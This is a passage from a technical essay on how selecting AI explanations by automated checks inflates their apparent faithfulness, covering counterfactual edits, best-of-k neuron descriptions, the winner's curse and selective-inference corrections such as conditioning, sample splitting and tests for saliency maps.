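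That closeness score has the opposite flaw to excess distance. It includes failed edits, so a model could get a perfect score by changing nothing. One prompt variant had the model first list the words responsible for its answer and then change only those. For Qwen2.5-72B on film reviews, this raised closeness from 0.78 to 0.89 and made the edits match the words human annotators had marked more closely. But the share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 94% to 83%. A team that chose its prompt by closeness and human agreement would have picked the less faithful one. Readers need the validity rate to interpret any measure of edit size.

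### What a resample-and-filter pipeline would show

Mayne and colleagues collected one edit per record under each prompt. They did not run a pipeline that samples until an edit passes and shows only that one, so we have to infer its output from their results.

The check would discard almost nothing with the plain prompt, because nearly every first attempt passes. Selection bias would be slight, but the explanations would be about as uninformative as the mansion example.

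With the minimal prompt, the filter would reject many edits. For o3 on the heart-disease data, only 32% are valid. If every patient had the same 32% chance on each draw, five draws would produce a valid edit for 85% of patients. If edits were always valid for some patients and never for the rest, only 32% of patients would get a valid edit, however often the software retried. The true figure must lie between these limits, but its exact value can't be determined from the published averages. It is probably well below 85%, because whether a cautious edit is valid depends so much on how close the patient is to the boundary.

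Most of the explanations on the clinician's screen would be true, since the subject model does change its answer when the record changes in that way. But the screen would be badly misleading about the explainer, because every edit shown works, while two thirds of first attempts fail. It would also distort the clinician's picture of the subject model. Borderline patients would be overrepresented, and a clinician who saw one diagnosis after another flip with a small change in blood pressure could easily conclude that the model's decisions are fragile. They may be quite stable for most patients, but the small edits that failed to change those decisions would never appear on the screen.

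Retrying would reduce this distortion if the explainer's edits varied in size, because a larger edit would eventually reach the boundary for patients further from it. The explanations would then become less minimal as coverage rose. If one patient had several valid edits, the software would also need a rule for choosing between them, which is a matter for reporting standards.

The closest published pipeline is in *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), where a language model edited a text to flip a classifier's label and kept revising it until the label flipped or the attempts ran out. The classifier was a separate, much smaller model, so the edits were not self-explanations. Even without feedback on why an edit had failed, retrying eventually flipped the label for 96% of film reviews. In a harder task, where the language model edited one sentence to change its logical relation to another,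 fewer than 30% of first attempts worked and retrying raised the total to only 51%. If every attempt had a 30% chance of working, two attempts would have been enough to reach 51%, so some sentences were evidently much harder than others. Across all tasks, the pipeline's flip rate was on average 78.8% higher than that of three earlier methods, and its edits were about 5% less similar to the original text.

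Retrying the check is riskier than retrying the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for variation between runs. Mayne and colleagues had measured this variation for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data. They wrote 50 versions of the prediction prompt with o3's help and ran each with random sampling. Of the originally invalid edits, 91.4% stayed invalid in all 50 versions, so an unstable decision boundary can't explain most of the failures.

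Llama's minimal edits were valid for about 292 of the 1,920 people and invalid for about 1,628, so the other 8.6% of invalid edits comes to about 140. A pipeline that reran each failed check with new wording, up to 50 times, would pass these edits too, and they would make up nearly a third of everything it passed. Llama's answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, where a good minimal edit should land, so the explanations that look most precise are also the most likely to pass by luck.

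### Explanations that nobody filtered

A model can be poor at locating its decision boundary and still describe its decisions usefully. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) found simulatability gains of 11% to 37% using one explanation per input, with no filter. Other models made the predictions, on records that usually differed from the original in one or two features. The gains therefore reflect the explainer's ordinary output, which is what a clinician would get on a ward without a check.

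This result is compatible with the 2025 one because the tasks differ. Knowing that a patient's blood pressure mattered more than his cholesterol helps an observer predict the answer for a similar patient, but the observer still can't tell whether the threshold is 110 or 130. The records in the 2026 study also grouped numbers into broad bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so an explanation rarely needed to be exact. The gain shrank as the second record became less similar to the first, though the researchers tested this only on Qwen3-32B.

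Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. When the subject model's answer stayed the same, the five predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. An explanation can help an observer predict that a decision will hold even if it doesn't show where the decision would change.

The averages also hide failures. On moral dilemmas, the mean gain was only 6%, and explanations by Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4%. Mayne and colleagues warn that such an average may not be enough for safety-critical uses that need worst-case guarantees.

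It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better by a statistically reliable 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, which is almost nine tenths as large.

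*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found even less self-knowledge when models were asked about their general behaviour, such as how often they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure. Models' direct predictions about themselves correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. These were forecasts of behaviour rates, not explanations of particular decisions, so they don't contradict the simulatability results. But the findings suggest that much of what models write about themselves would be equally true of other models.

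Predictors can also create a selection effect by declining to answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a test in which the predictor, GPT-3.5, could abstain. On one set of questions, seeing the explanation raised the share it got right from 37% to 62%, mostly because it attempted 90% of the questions instead of 51%. Its accuracy on those it attempted barely changed, from about 73% to 74%.

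### Supplying the missing fact

When a model says it rejected an option because the profile lacked some fact, it is also making a counterfactual claim, although someone else has to make the edit. Rastogi compared adding the missing fact with adding an irrelevant sentence. In 25 of about 380 items, the choice switched to the edited option only when the fact was added, and in 7 it switched only when the irrelevant sentence was added. The two edits had the same effect in the rest. The odds ratio of 3.57 therefore rests on only 32 items, and the switching rate was just under 5 percentage points higher with the fact than with the irrelevant sentence.

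Rastogi had designed the study around a different comparison. If lacking a date of death really counts against an option, adding the date should also help an option that lacks it but that the model never mentioned. In the run with the odds ratio of 3.57, this effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.24). In a second run, with six options instead of four, it was significant, but only because of one model.

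Errors in the check nearly changed the conclusions. An early version of the software that read the models' answers sometimes recorded the option a model had just rejected as the one it chose. This happened in 17.1% of the responses where Rastogi could verify the choice. With that error, six of the study's twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

The items were also selected, because each edit had to pass eight automatic checks. The check that excluded the most items required a third option that also lacked the named fact. In the four-option run, 387 of 1,204 items passed. The models had answered 72.9% of these correctly, compared with 50.2% of all the items attempted, so even this modest effect comes from questions the models were unusually good at.

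## Why a selected explanation does worse on fresh tests

The winning score in a best-of-*k* selection is usually too high. Measurement error raises some candidates' scores and lowers others', and a candidate with a raised score is more likely to win. The winner will probably score lower on fresh data.

Economists call this the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth 8 dollars, in which the winning bid averaged just over 10 dollars. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same problem occurs without rival bidders. Anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

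### Quality and luck

Suppose an explainer writes *k* descriptions of a neuron, and a simulator scores each one on a sample of passages. Call a description's average score over unlimited passages its long-run score. The observed score is the long-run score plus noise from the particular passages in the sample. If both vary independently between candidates and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ for the long-run score and $\sigma_n$ for the noise, then on average

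$$\text{winner's lead} = c_k\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \text{luck} = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_n^2}\times\text{winner's lead}$$

The lead is the winner's observed score minus the candidates' average score. $c_k$ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.97 for 25 draws.

Suppose $\sigma_q$ is 0.10, $\sigma_n$ is 0.05 and *k* is 25. These values are illustrative and not fitted to any data. The combined standard deviation is 0.112, so the winner scores about 0.22 above the average candidate. Noise accounts for a fifth of the variance and therefore a fifth of that lead, about 0.04. If the average candidate scores 0.40, the winner scores 0.62 when selected but would score about 0.58 on fresh passages. Selection still helped, since the winner remains much better than the average candidate.

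The size of the lead doesn't reveal how much of it is luck. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the lead unchanged but makes most of it luck:

| Candidates | Winner's lead | Luck if $\sigma_q=0.10$, $\sigma_n=0.05$ | Luck if $\sigma_q=0.05$, $\sigma_n=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on normal distributions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this by comparing the winner with the candidate that is truly best. The winner's observed score is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its score overstates its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's score does. The best candidate's overstatement averages zero because that candidate wasn't chosen by its score, so the winner's average overstatement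 can't be negative.

The overestimate is largest when all the candidates are equally good, because then the selected one's whole lead is luck. Smith and Winkler calculate that the best-looking of three equal options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than their paper first reported. Their 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, a case in which the best option is selected 73% of the time.

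Errors that all candidates share cause less selection bias. If a difficult set of passages lowers every description's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the winner gains no advantage.

Selecting by a pass mark can bias scores upward even with a single candidate. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) work out the case of a candidate whose true value is one standard deviation of noise below the mark. It passes only when noise raises its score by at least one standard deviation, so its passing scores are 1.53 standard deviations too high on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, that is an overstatement of nearly 0.08.

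Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops used the same questions for up to 20 rounds, so luck could accumulate. But in a separate analysis of single rounds, the best of four rewrites, chosen on 16 questions, kept only 1% to 51% of its lead on new questions.

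### Twenty-five descriptions per neuron

The neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues, whose five candidates for one neuron appeared earlier, come from a pipeline with a fresh test built in. The team, at the research lab Transluce, published it in October 2024. They divided a large collection of web text and chat logs into training, validation and test sets. For each neuron, the explainer saw 10 to 20 training passages that activated it strongly and wrote a description, and it did this 25 times with varied prompts. A simulator then scored each description on 25 validation passages, of which 20 were the neuron's strongest and five were random. The database kept the top scorer for each of 458,752 neurons, at a cost of under 5 cents per neuron. (It has separate descriptions for strong positive and strong negative responses.)

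For 100 random neurons, Choi and colleagues also scored the winning description on the test passages. The average score was 0.04 lower than on the validation passages, and the two sets were highly correlated. They concluded that overfitting was not a major problem at *k* = 25, though it may make some of their published scores slightly too high. Their conclusion seems reasonable for a database of this kind. The drop happens to match the luck in the illustration above, but many other combinations of spread and noise would produce it.

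Other pipelines are much noisier. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how simulation scores varied for features, which are patterns of neuron activity that researchers extract with a second, smaller network. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The difference may be partly because Choi and colleagues took their strongest passages from billions of words, while this study sampled 10,000 short sequences. This noise matters when searching a database for its best-explained neurons, because the search selects on the score again, this time between neurons.

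Transluce's scores rose with the number of candidates, *k*, along a power law, slowing towards a ceiling. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the average winning score for up to 50. However, the team calculated these averages on the same validation passages used to pick the winners, so part of the rise is luck. The winner's lead also grows as the candidates become more varied. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, and Choi and colleagues suspect this is because it made the descriptions more alike.

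They then trained a better explainer on the winners, a step called distillation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 random neurons, and the team trained it to produce the top-scoring one directly from the example passages. This new explainer wrote the database's 25 candidates per neuron. The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match the new explainer's best-of-50 score. Distillation therefore improves the explainer's ordinary output as the scorer measures it, but it also trains the explainer to produce whatever else consistently raises the score. Later systems use the neuron's responses more directly. *NeuronScope* (2026) repeatedly revises a description based on those responses, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains its explainer on preferences based on them.

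### When the scorer is wrong

Fresh passages remove luck because they bring new noise, but they don't correct a scorer that consistently overrates certain descriptions. In the illustration, suppose a description's long-run score is its accuracy (standard deviation 0.08) plus the scorer's bias for or against it (standard deviation 0.06). The combined standard deviation is still 0.10 and the winner still leads by 0.22, but now about 0.11 of that lead is accuracy, 0.06 is bias and 0.04 is luck. A fresh test with the same scorer removes the luck but leaves the bias. As *Decision System Engineering* notes, when candidates have different biases, the winner is selected partly for its bias.

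Choi and colleagues had reason to worry about this when they compared their explainer with a human expert. The expert, a member of the team, spent six hours describing 100 neurons and could revise each description to raise its score. For both writers, the team chose the best description on the validation passages and scored it on the test passages, which removed the luck. The explainer averaged 0.61 and the human 0.55. But the simulator had learned its job from descriptions by a similar explainer, so it might have favoured that style. The team therefore repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no such training:

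| Simulator | Explainer | Human | Neurons on which the explainer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on similar descriptions | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| No special training | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The explainer kept its lead, though with weaker statistical support (*p* = 0.02 instead of 4 × 10⁻⁹). The lead was about the same share of the human's score, 11% with one simulator and 12% with the other, so there is little sign that the trained simulator favoured the explainer. But changing the simulator lowered the explainer's average score by 0.23, whereas fresh passages had lowered it by 0.04. Much of the larger drop may reflect a less skilled simulator, as Choi and colleagues expected. A score of 0.61 is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of a description's accuracy, even when it comes from a fresh test.

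*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a different standard to 300 descriptions, chosen at random from the GPT-4 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's study of GPT-2. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put these into sentences and recorded whether the neuron responded. They also collected text that did activate the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the items that its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the items that the neuron responded to. One neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

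Huang and colleagues explain how such a description can score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", so only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the error. If 1% of passages contain "2001", there is a 95% chance that none of the five random ones does, in which case the description would get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. A fresh test with five new random passages would miss the error just as often, so the description would pass both tests about 90% of the time.

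Huang and colleagues' standard was in some ways stricter than OpenAI's score. They counted any response above zero as activation, while OpenAI's score is a correlation, which depends mostly on strong responses. OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, and had warned that the descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between the original score and their own combined measure. Every description in their sample had scored at least 0.8, so we can conclude little from this about whether the score separates good descriptions from bad ones overall. It does suggest that the score is little help in choosing among the top scorers, which is how best-of-*k* selection uses it.

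Simulation scores have a known weakness: they can be high even when a description is too broad. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", where a description that just says "stop" can still score highly. Catching this error requires a different test. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had human raters judge descriptions of neurons in image models against the full range of inputs, not only those that activate the neuron most strongly. Rating every image would have been far too expensive, so they chose the images most likely to affect the result and corrected for that choice in the calculation. Along with a better way to combine the raters' answers, this cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

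A rule that ignores the description can also outperform a scorer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test in which a language model is given a description and some passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. The software that built the test usually marked more words in the wrong examples than in the right ones. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached 97% accuracy (averaged over right and wrong examples), compared with 84% for the language models whose verdicts were recorded. New passages prepared by the same software would contain the same clue.

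Chen did not find that the language models had used the clue, and removing it left one scorer's results unchanged, so the published rankings may be sound. But if a rule can do that well without the description, a high score alone is not evidence that the description is right. Chen recommends checking that the score falls sharply when the scorer gets another feature's description. In one such test, on ordinary passages without the clues, the average correlation was 0.33 with the real descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

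### Programs that fit every example

With a pass/fail check, every surviving explanation has the same perfect result, so there is no lead to discount. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong in that case. The study used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to express the rule, and in some runs an automatic search then modified them. A program passed if it produced the correct second grid for every pair shown.

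The pipeline found passing programs for 106 of the 120 puzzles but solved at most 68. At least 38 puzzles, more than a third of the 106, went unsolved even though a program fitted all the evidence. Many different rules can fit when there are only a few examples. In *Hypothesis Search*, described earlier, programs that fitted the examples almost always worked on new ones, so how well a pass predicts success on new examples depends heavily on the task.

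The check passed nearly all correct programs, but it also passed many wrong ones. In each run of 120 puzzles, at most two programs gave the right answer on the new grid after failing a worked example. Better selection among the passing programs would have helped only a little, because most of the unsolved puzzles had no correct program to choose. When the model wrote 16 programs per puzzle, 102 to 106 puzzles had at least one program that passed, and 71 or 72 had at least one that passed and was also right on the new grid. The pipeline submitted a right one for 61 to 64.

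Stopping at the first program that passed saved 73% of the 16-program budget but reduced the average score from 66 puzzles to 56. Waiting for two passing programs that gave different answers on the new grid saved 38% without reducing accuracy. The test allows two attempts, so the pipeline could submit both answers. The disagreement is also useful to someone who has to rely on a single explanation, because they can tell that at least one of the two programs is wrong without knowing the correct answer.

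These programs explain puzzles, and the researchers did not present them as accounts of how Gemini works. But the same model solved 93 puzzles when it could answer directly, without a program. It solved 28 of these only by answering directly, and for 27 of the 28, at least one pipeline had found a program that passed every worked example and then failed on the new grid. Anyone who offered that program as the reason for the model's direct answer would have been wrong, because their outputs differed. The gap between answering directly and writing programs was larger with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It solved an average of 110 puzzles directly and 67 by writing up to eight programs per puzzle in the same restricted language.

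## Statistical inference after an explanation has been selected

The usual formulas for p-values and confidence intervals assume that someone chose the claim before seeing the data. This assumption fails when a check uses the data to select an explanation and an analyst then tests that explanation on the same data. Their nominal error rates then no longer hold for the explanations that pass the check.

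### Eight correct predictions out of ten

Suppose the hospital's explainer writes general rules, such as "the model answers 'high risk' when systolic blood pressure is above 130". The software uses each rule to predict the subject model's answers on ten randomly drawn patient records, and keeps the rule if at least eight predictions are correct. Always guessing the subject model's most common answer would be right 60% of the time, so a useful rule has to be right more often than that.

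If 1,000 rules each have a true accuracy of exactly 60%, then on average 121 of them get eight out of ten predictions right, 40 get nine and 6 get all ten. The software keeps these 167 rules, or 17%. Their average score is 83%, compared with a true accuracy of 60%, so a pass mark also produces the winner's curse.

A clinician now reads a rule that scored nine out of ten and asks whether it is better than guessing. The ordinary p-value is the probability that a rule with 60% accuracy would score nine or more, which is 0.046. By the usual 5% standard, the result is significant. But the clinician only ever sees rules that scored at least eight, and among those a score of nine or ten is common even when the rule is worthless:

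$$P(X\ge 9\mid X\ge 8)=\frac{P(X\ge 9)}{P(X\ge 8)}=\frac{0.046}{0.167}=0.28$$

So if the clinician applied the ordinary test to every worthless rule on the screen, 28% of them would appear to beat guessing.

Confidence intervals also fail after selection. The ordinary 95% interval for a score of eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, and higher scores give higher intervals. If a rule's true accuracy is 40%, any interval shown with it will therefore exclude the true value. The software keeps such a rule only 1.2% of the time, so the intervals still have their stated coverage across all rules, but a user who sees only the kept rules cannot rely on that coverage.

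Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, describe the same problem in published science. Suppose many research groups each measure an effect with a standard error of 1, and follow up only estimates more than 1 away from zero. Under the usual test, they declare an effect real if its estimate is more than 1.96 away from zero. Among the nonexistent effects they follow up, they will wrongly declare 16% real instead of 5%. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%. Fithian and colleagues call the error rate among the claims that people test the *selective type I error*, and their guiding principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

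### Sample splitting

The simplest remedy is to choose the explanation with one part of the data and test it with the other. If the two parts are independent, the ordinary test on the second part keeps its 5% error rate, however complicated the choice was. Geneticists routinely use one group of people to find promising genes and a separate group to confirm them.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step. If the hospital used five of its ten records to choose a rule and the other five to test it, even a perfect score on the test records would have a p-value of 0.6⁵, or 0.078. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test could not show that any rule beats guessing.

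The two parts of the data must also be independent. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, split simulated datasets by taking alternate observations. The test's error rate stayed at 5% when the observations were independent but rose above 5% when neighbouring observations were correlated. A team that reworded one patient's record ten times and divided the versions into two sets would have a similar problem, because both sets would share whatever was unusual about that patient.

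Data fission, a method by Leiner, Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas, adds noise to split a single measurement that can't otherwise be divided. If a measurement *Y* has normal error with a known variance, the analyst generates independent normal noise *W* with the same variance, chooses the claim using *Y* + *W* and tests it using *Y* − *W*. These two values are independent, but each has twice the variance of *Y*.

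### Conditioning on selection

The p-value of 0.28 comes from the second remedy, which is to compare the result only with other results that would have led to the same selection. The set of such results is the *selection event*, here a score of at least eight. The same reasoning gives corrected intervals and estimates:

| Correct out of 10 | Ordinary p-value | Conditional p-value | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval | Conditional estimate |
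|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 44% to 97% | 0% to 97% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.046 | 0.28 | 56% to 99.7% | 10% to 99.7% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 69% to 100% | 55% to 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the conditional maximum-likelihood estimate, the accuracy that makes the observed score most probable given that the software kept the rule. For a score of eight, this estimate is 0%. If the true accuracy is *p*, the probability that a kept rule scored exactly eight is

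$$P(X=8\mid X\ge 8)=\frac{45(1-p)^2}{45(1-p)^2+10p(1-p)+p^2}$$

which rises towards 1 as *p* falls towards zero. A very bad rule almost never passes, but when it does, it nearly always passes with the minimum score. Nobody should conclude that the rule is always wrong. Once we know that it passed, a score of eight is simply the least informative result it could have had, as the interval from 0% to 97% makes plain.

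The correction depends on how the software selected the rule, but not on how many rules it rejected first, as long as each rule had its own independent trials. In best-of-*k* selection, a candidate has to match or beat the runner-up. If the winner scored nine, the runner-up scored eight and ties would have gone to the winner, the cutoff is again eight and the p-value 0.28. In "Inference on Winners", Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey construct estimates for this problem that are equally likely to be too high or too low. They also combine conditional intervals with more conservative ones, because a conditional interval can become extremely wide when the runner-up is close.

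For more complicated choices, the hard part is working out the selection event. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, did this for the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and selects the remaining variables. They showed that the values of the outcome data *y* that lead the lasso to select the same variables with the same coefficient signs are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, $Ay\le b$.

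The test for one coefficient lets its estimate vary and holds fixed the part of the data that carries no information about it. The inequalities then reduce to a lower and an upper limit on the estimate. Selection cuts off the normal distribution that the estimate would otherwise follow at those limits. The p-value is a ratio of two areas under the curve, just as 0.28 is a ratio of two binomial probabilities.

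Conditioning uses data more efficiently than splitting because the test ignores only the fact that the claim passed, rather than everything about the first part of the data. Fithian and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, a better test than splitting exists, and they call their version *data carving*. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) also shows that, in a version of the file-drawer problem, carving rejects false claims more often than splitting with the same control of errors.

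In the hospital example, suppose the software runs ten more trials on each rule it keeps. A test on the new trials alone would require at least nine correct, and would approve 4.6% of worthless rules (60% accuracy) and 74% of good ones (90% accuracy). A carved test would pool all 20 trials, account for the first ten having included at least eight correct, and require at least 18 correct in total. It would approve 2.2% of the worthless rules and 73% of the good ones.

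### Simultaneous coverage and the false coverage rate

The third remedy works however the analyst chooses the model, even if by eye. Berk and colleagues (2013) construct intervals for all the coefficients an analyst might report, wide enough that there is a 95% chance that every reported interval contains its coefficient. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) describes their approach as allowing for every selection procedure that could have produced the chosen model.

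The crudest way to get this guarantee is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of possible claims. If the hospital tests 100 rules, each rule gets a 99.95% interval. For a score of nine out of ten, that interval starts at 32% instead of 56%. Berk and colleagues get narrower intervals than Bonferroni by using the correlations between estimates, but Lee and colleagues still call the standard very stringent when there are many variables.

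The *false coverage rate* is a more lenient standard, introduced by Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005). It is the expected share of the reported intervals that miss the truth, counted as zero when there is nothing to report. If an analyst keeps *R* of *m* claims and wants a rate of at most *q*, each kept claim gets an interval at level

$$1-\frac{Rq}{m}$$

This adjustment works when the estimates are independent and the selection rule is simple, such as a fixed pass mark. If the hospital keeps 20 of its 100 rules and sets *q* at 5%, each kept rule gets a 99% interval, and on average at most one in 20 of the reported intervals will miss the true value. If it had kept only two rules, each would have needed a 99.9% interval.

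The four methods give very different intervals for the same score of nine out of ten:

| Method | Interval starts at | What the 95% refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 56% | A rule chosen before the trials |
| False coverage rate, 20 of 100 kept | 46% | The average share of kept intervals that are right |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni), 100 rules | 32% | The chance that all the intervals are right |
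| Conditional | 10% | The chance that this interval is right, given that the rule passed |

All four intervals end above 99%. The conditional interval is the widest here because a score of nine is so close to the pass mark. After a perfect score, it would start at 55% and the simultaneous interval at 44%.

The false coverage rate can be low even when every interval a reader sees is wrong. Suppose the hospital tests a single rule, whose true accuracy is 40%. With one rule tested and one kept, the formula gives an ordinary 95% interval, which would miss the true accuracy every time the software showed it. But the software shows the interval only 1.2% of the time, and the other 98.8% count as no error, so the false coverage rate is 1.2%. Conditional coverage prevents this. Lee and colleagues prove that conditional coverage also keeps the false coverage rate within the same limit, so it is the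 stronger guarantee. Benjamini and Yekutieli considered conditioning on selection too conservative, but Lee and colleagues found that it can give reasonable intervals in a wide variety of settings.

### Why fresh trials are usually better

Running new trials on the selected explanation is a form of sample splitting in which the test data don't have to be taken from the data used for selection. New trials take little compute for most of the explanations discussed so far. For example, testing a rule on another patient record takes one more query to the subject model.

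Testing a selected rule on fresh trials is much more informative than reanalysing the original ones. Suppose a rule with a true accuracy of 90% has passed the hospital's check. The conditional test on the original ten trials would show that it is better than guessing only if it had scored ten out of ten, which happens for 38% of such rules. A test on ten fresh trials would identify 74% of them, and one on 30 fresh trials would identify 99%, with no more than a 5% chance of approving a rule no better than guessing. If the rule got 27 of 30 fresh predictions right, the ordinary 95% interval would run from 73% to 98%. The conditional interval after nine out of ten runs from 10% to 99.7%, so the clinician learns almost nothing from it.

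Analysts who test an explanation on fresh trials don't need to know how it was chosen. The ordinary formulas are valid whether the software used a pass mark, the software took the best of 25, or an engineer picked a favourite.

The explanation has to be final before the fresh trials begin. If the software discards an explanation that does badly on those trials and tries another, the trials become a second check, and scores on them also need correcting for selection.

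Conditioning makes more sense when new data are unavailable or expensive. A research team may have a fixed set of patient records, or may have to pay people to rate each explanation. When an explanation is of a single input, there may be nothing else to test it on. A radiologist who wants to know why a network flagged a particular scan can't get 30 new copies of it with independent noise. Most applications of selective inference to AI explanations involve explanations of a single input.

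### Tests for saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as areas of a brain scan, that most influenced a network's output. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, treat the marked region as a hypothesis that the network selected from the image. Their test compares the region's average brightness with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan. Noise can both make an area unusually bright and cause the map to mark it, so an ordinary comparison exaggerates the difference.

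For one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 to two decimal places, and the selective p-value was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. In simulations, the selective test detected the most real differences among the methods that kept false positives at 5%. A Bonferroni correction detected the fewest, because an image with *n* pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions to correct for.

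The calculation resembles the one for the lasso because many common neural network operations are piecewise linear, meaning that each follows one linear formula until the input crosses a threshold, and then another. Miwa and colleagues vary the image along a single line, find the points where some formula changes, and check whether the map still marks the same region in each interval between those points. The selection event consists of the intervals where it does.

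*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) extended this to graph networks, which process data as points joined by links. The researchers applied it to brain activity recorded by 28 scalp sensors. They cut each one-second recording into ten segments per sensor, giving 280 points, and compared the average signal in the segments the map marked as important with the average in those it marked as unimportant. In an example without the brain response they were looking for, the ordinary p-value was misleadingly small and the selective one was large. They point out that splitting the data is impossible here, because a saliency map explains one specific input.

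The software package *si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) automates this calculation for image networks built from standard linear and piecewise-linear operations. The user loads a trained network in a standard file format and chooses whether to compare the marked region with the rest of the image, its immediate surroundings or a reference image. In a demonstration on an image of pure noise, the selective p-value was 0.43, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary test and 1.0 for the Bonferroni correction.

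### A test for selected features, step by step

Other tests concern which features of a dataset, such as blood pressure or age, matter. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) scores features with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A feature's score here is how much adding it improves a regression model's fit to the outcome, averaged over every combination of the other features. In the main experiments, the procedure selects the two highest-scoring of ten features and then tests one of them, picked at random.

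1. Choose the strength of the regression's penalty on complexity from 17 options by cross-validation, which tests each option on held-out parts of the data. Calculate every feature's Shapley score and select the top two.
2. State the null hypothesis for the feature to be tested: without noise, adding it would not improve the fit, either alone or alongside the other selected feature.
3. Isolate the part of the outcome data that bears on this hypothesis and measure its size *r*, in units of the noise. If someone had chosen the feature in advance and the null hypothesis were true, *r* would follow a known distribution, the chi distribution.
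4. Hold everything else about the data fixed and let *r* vary. Find the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of values for which the procedure would still select the same two features and the same penalty. Each comparison between a selected and an unselected feature, or between two penalties, is a quadratic inequality in *r*. There are only 32 of them to solve.
5. Calculate the p-value as the share of the chi distribution within $\mathcal{Z}$ that lies at or above the observed value:

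$$p=\frac{P(r\ge r_{\text{obs}}\ \text{and}\ r\in\mathcal{Z})}{P(r\in\mathcal{Z})}$$

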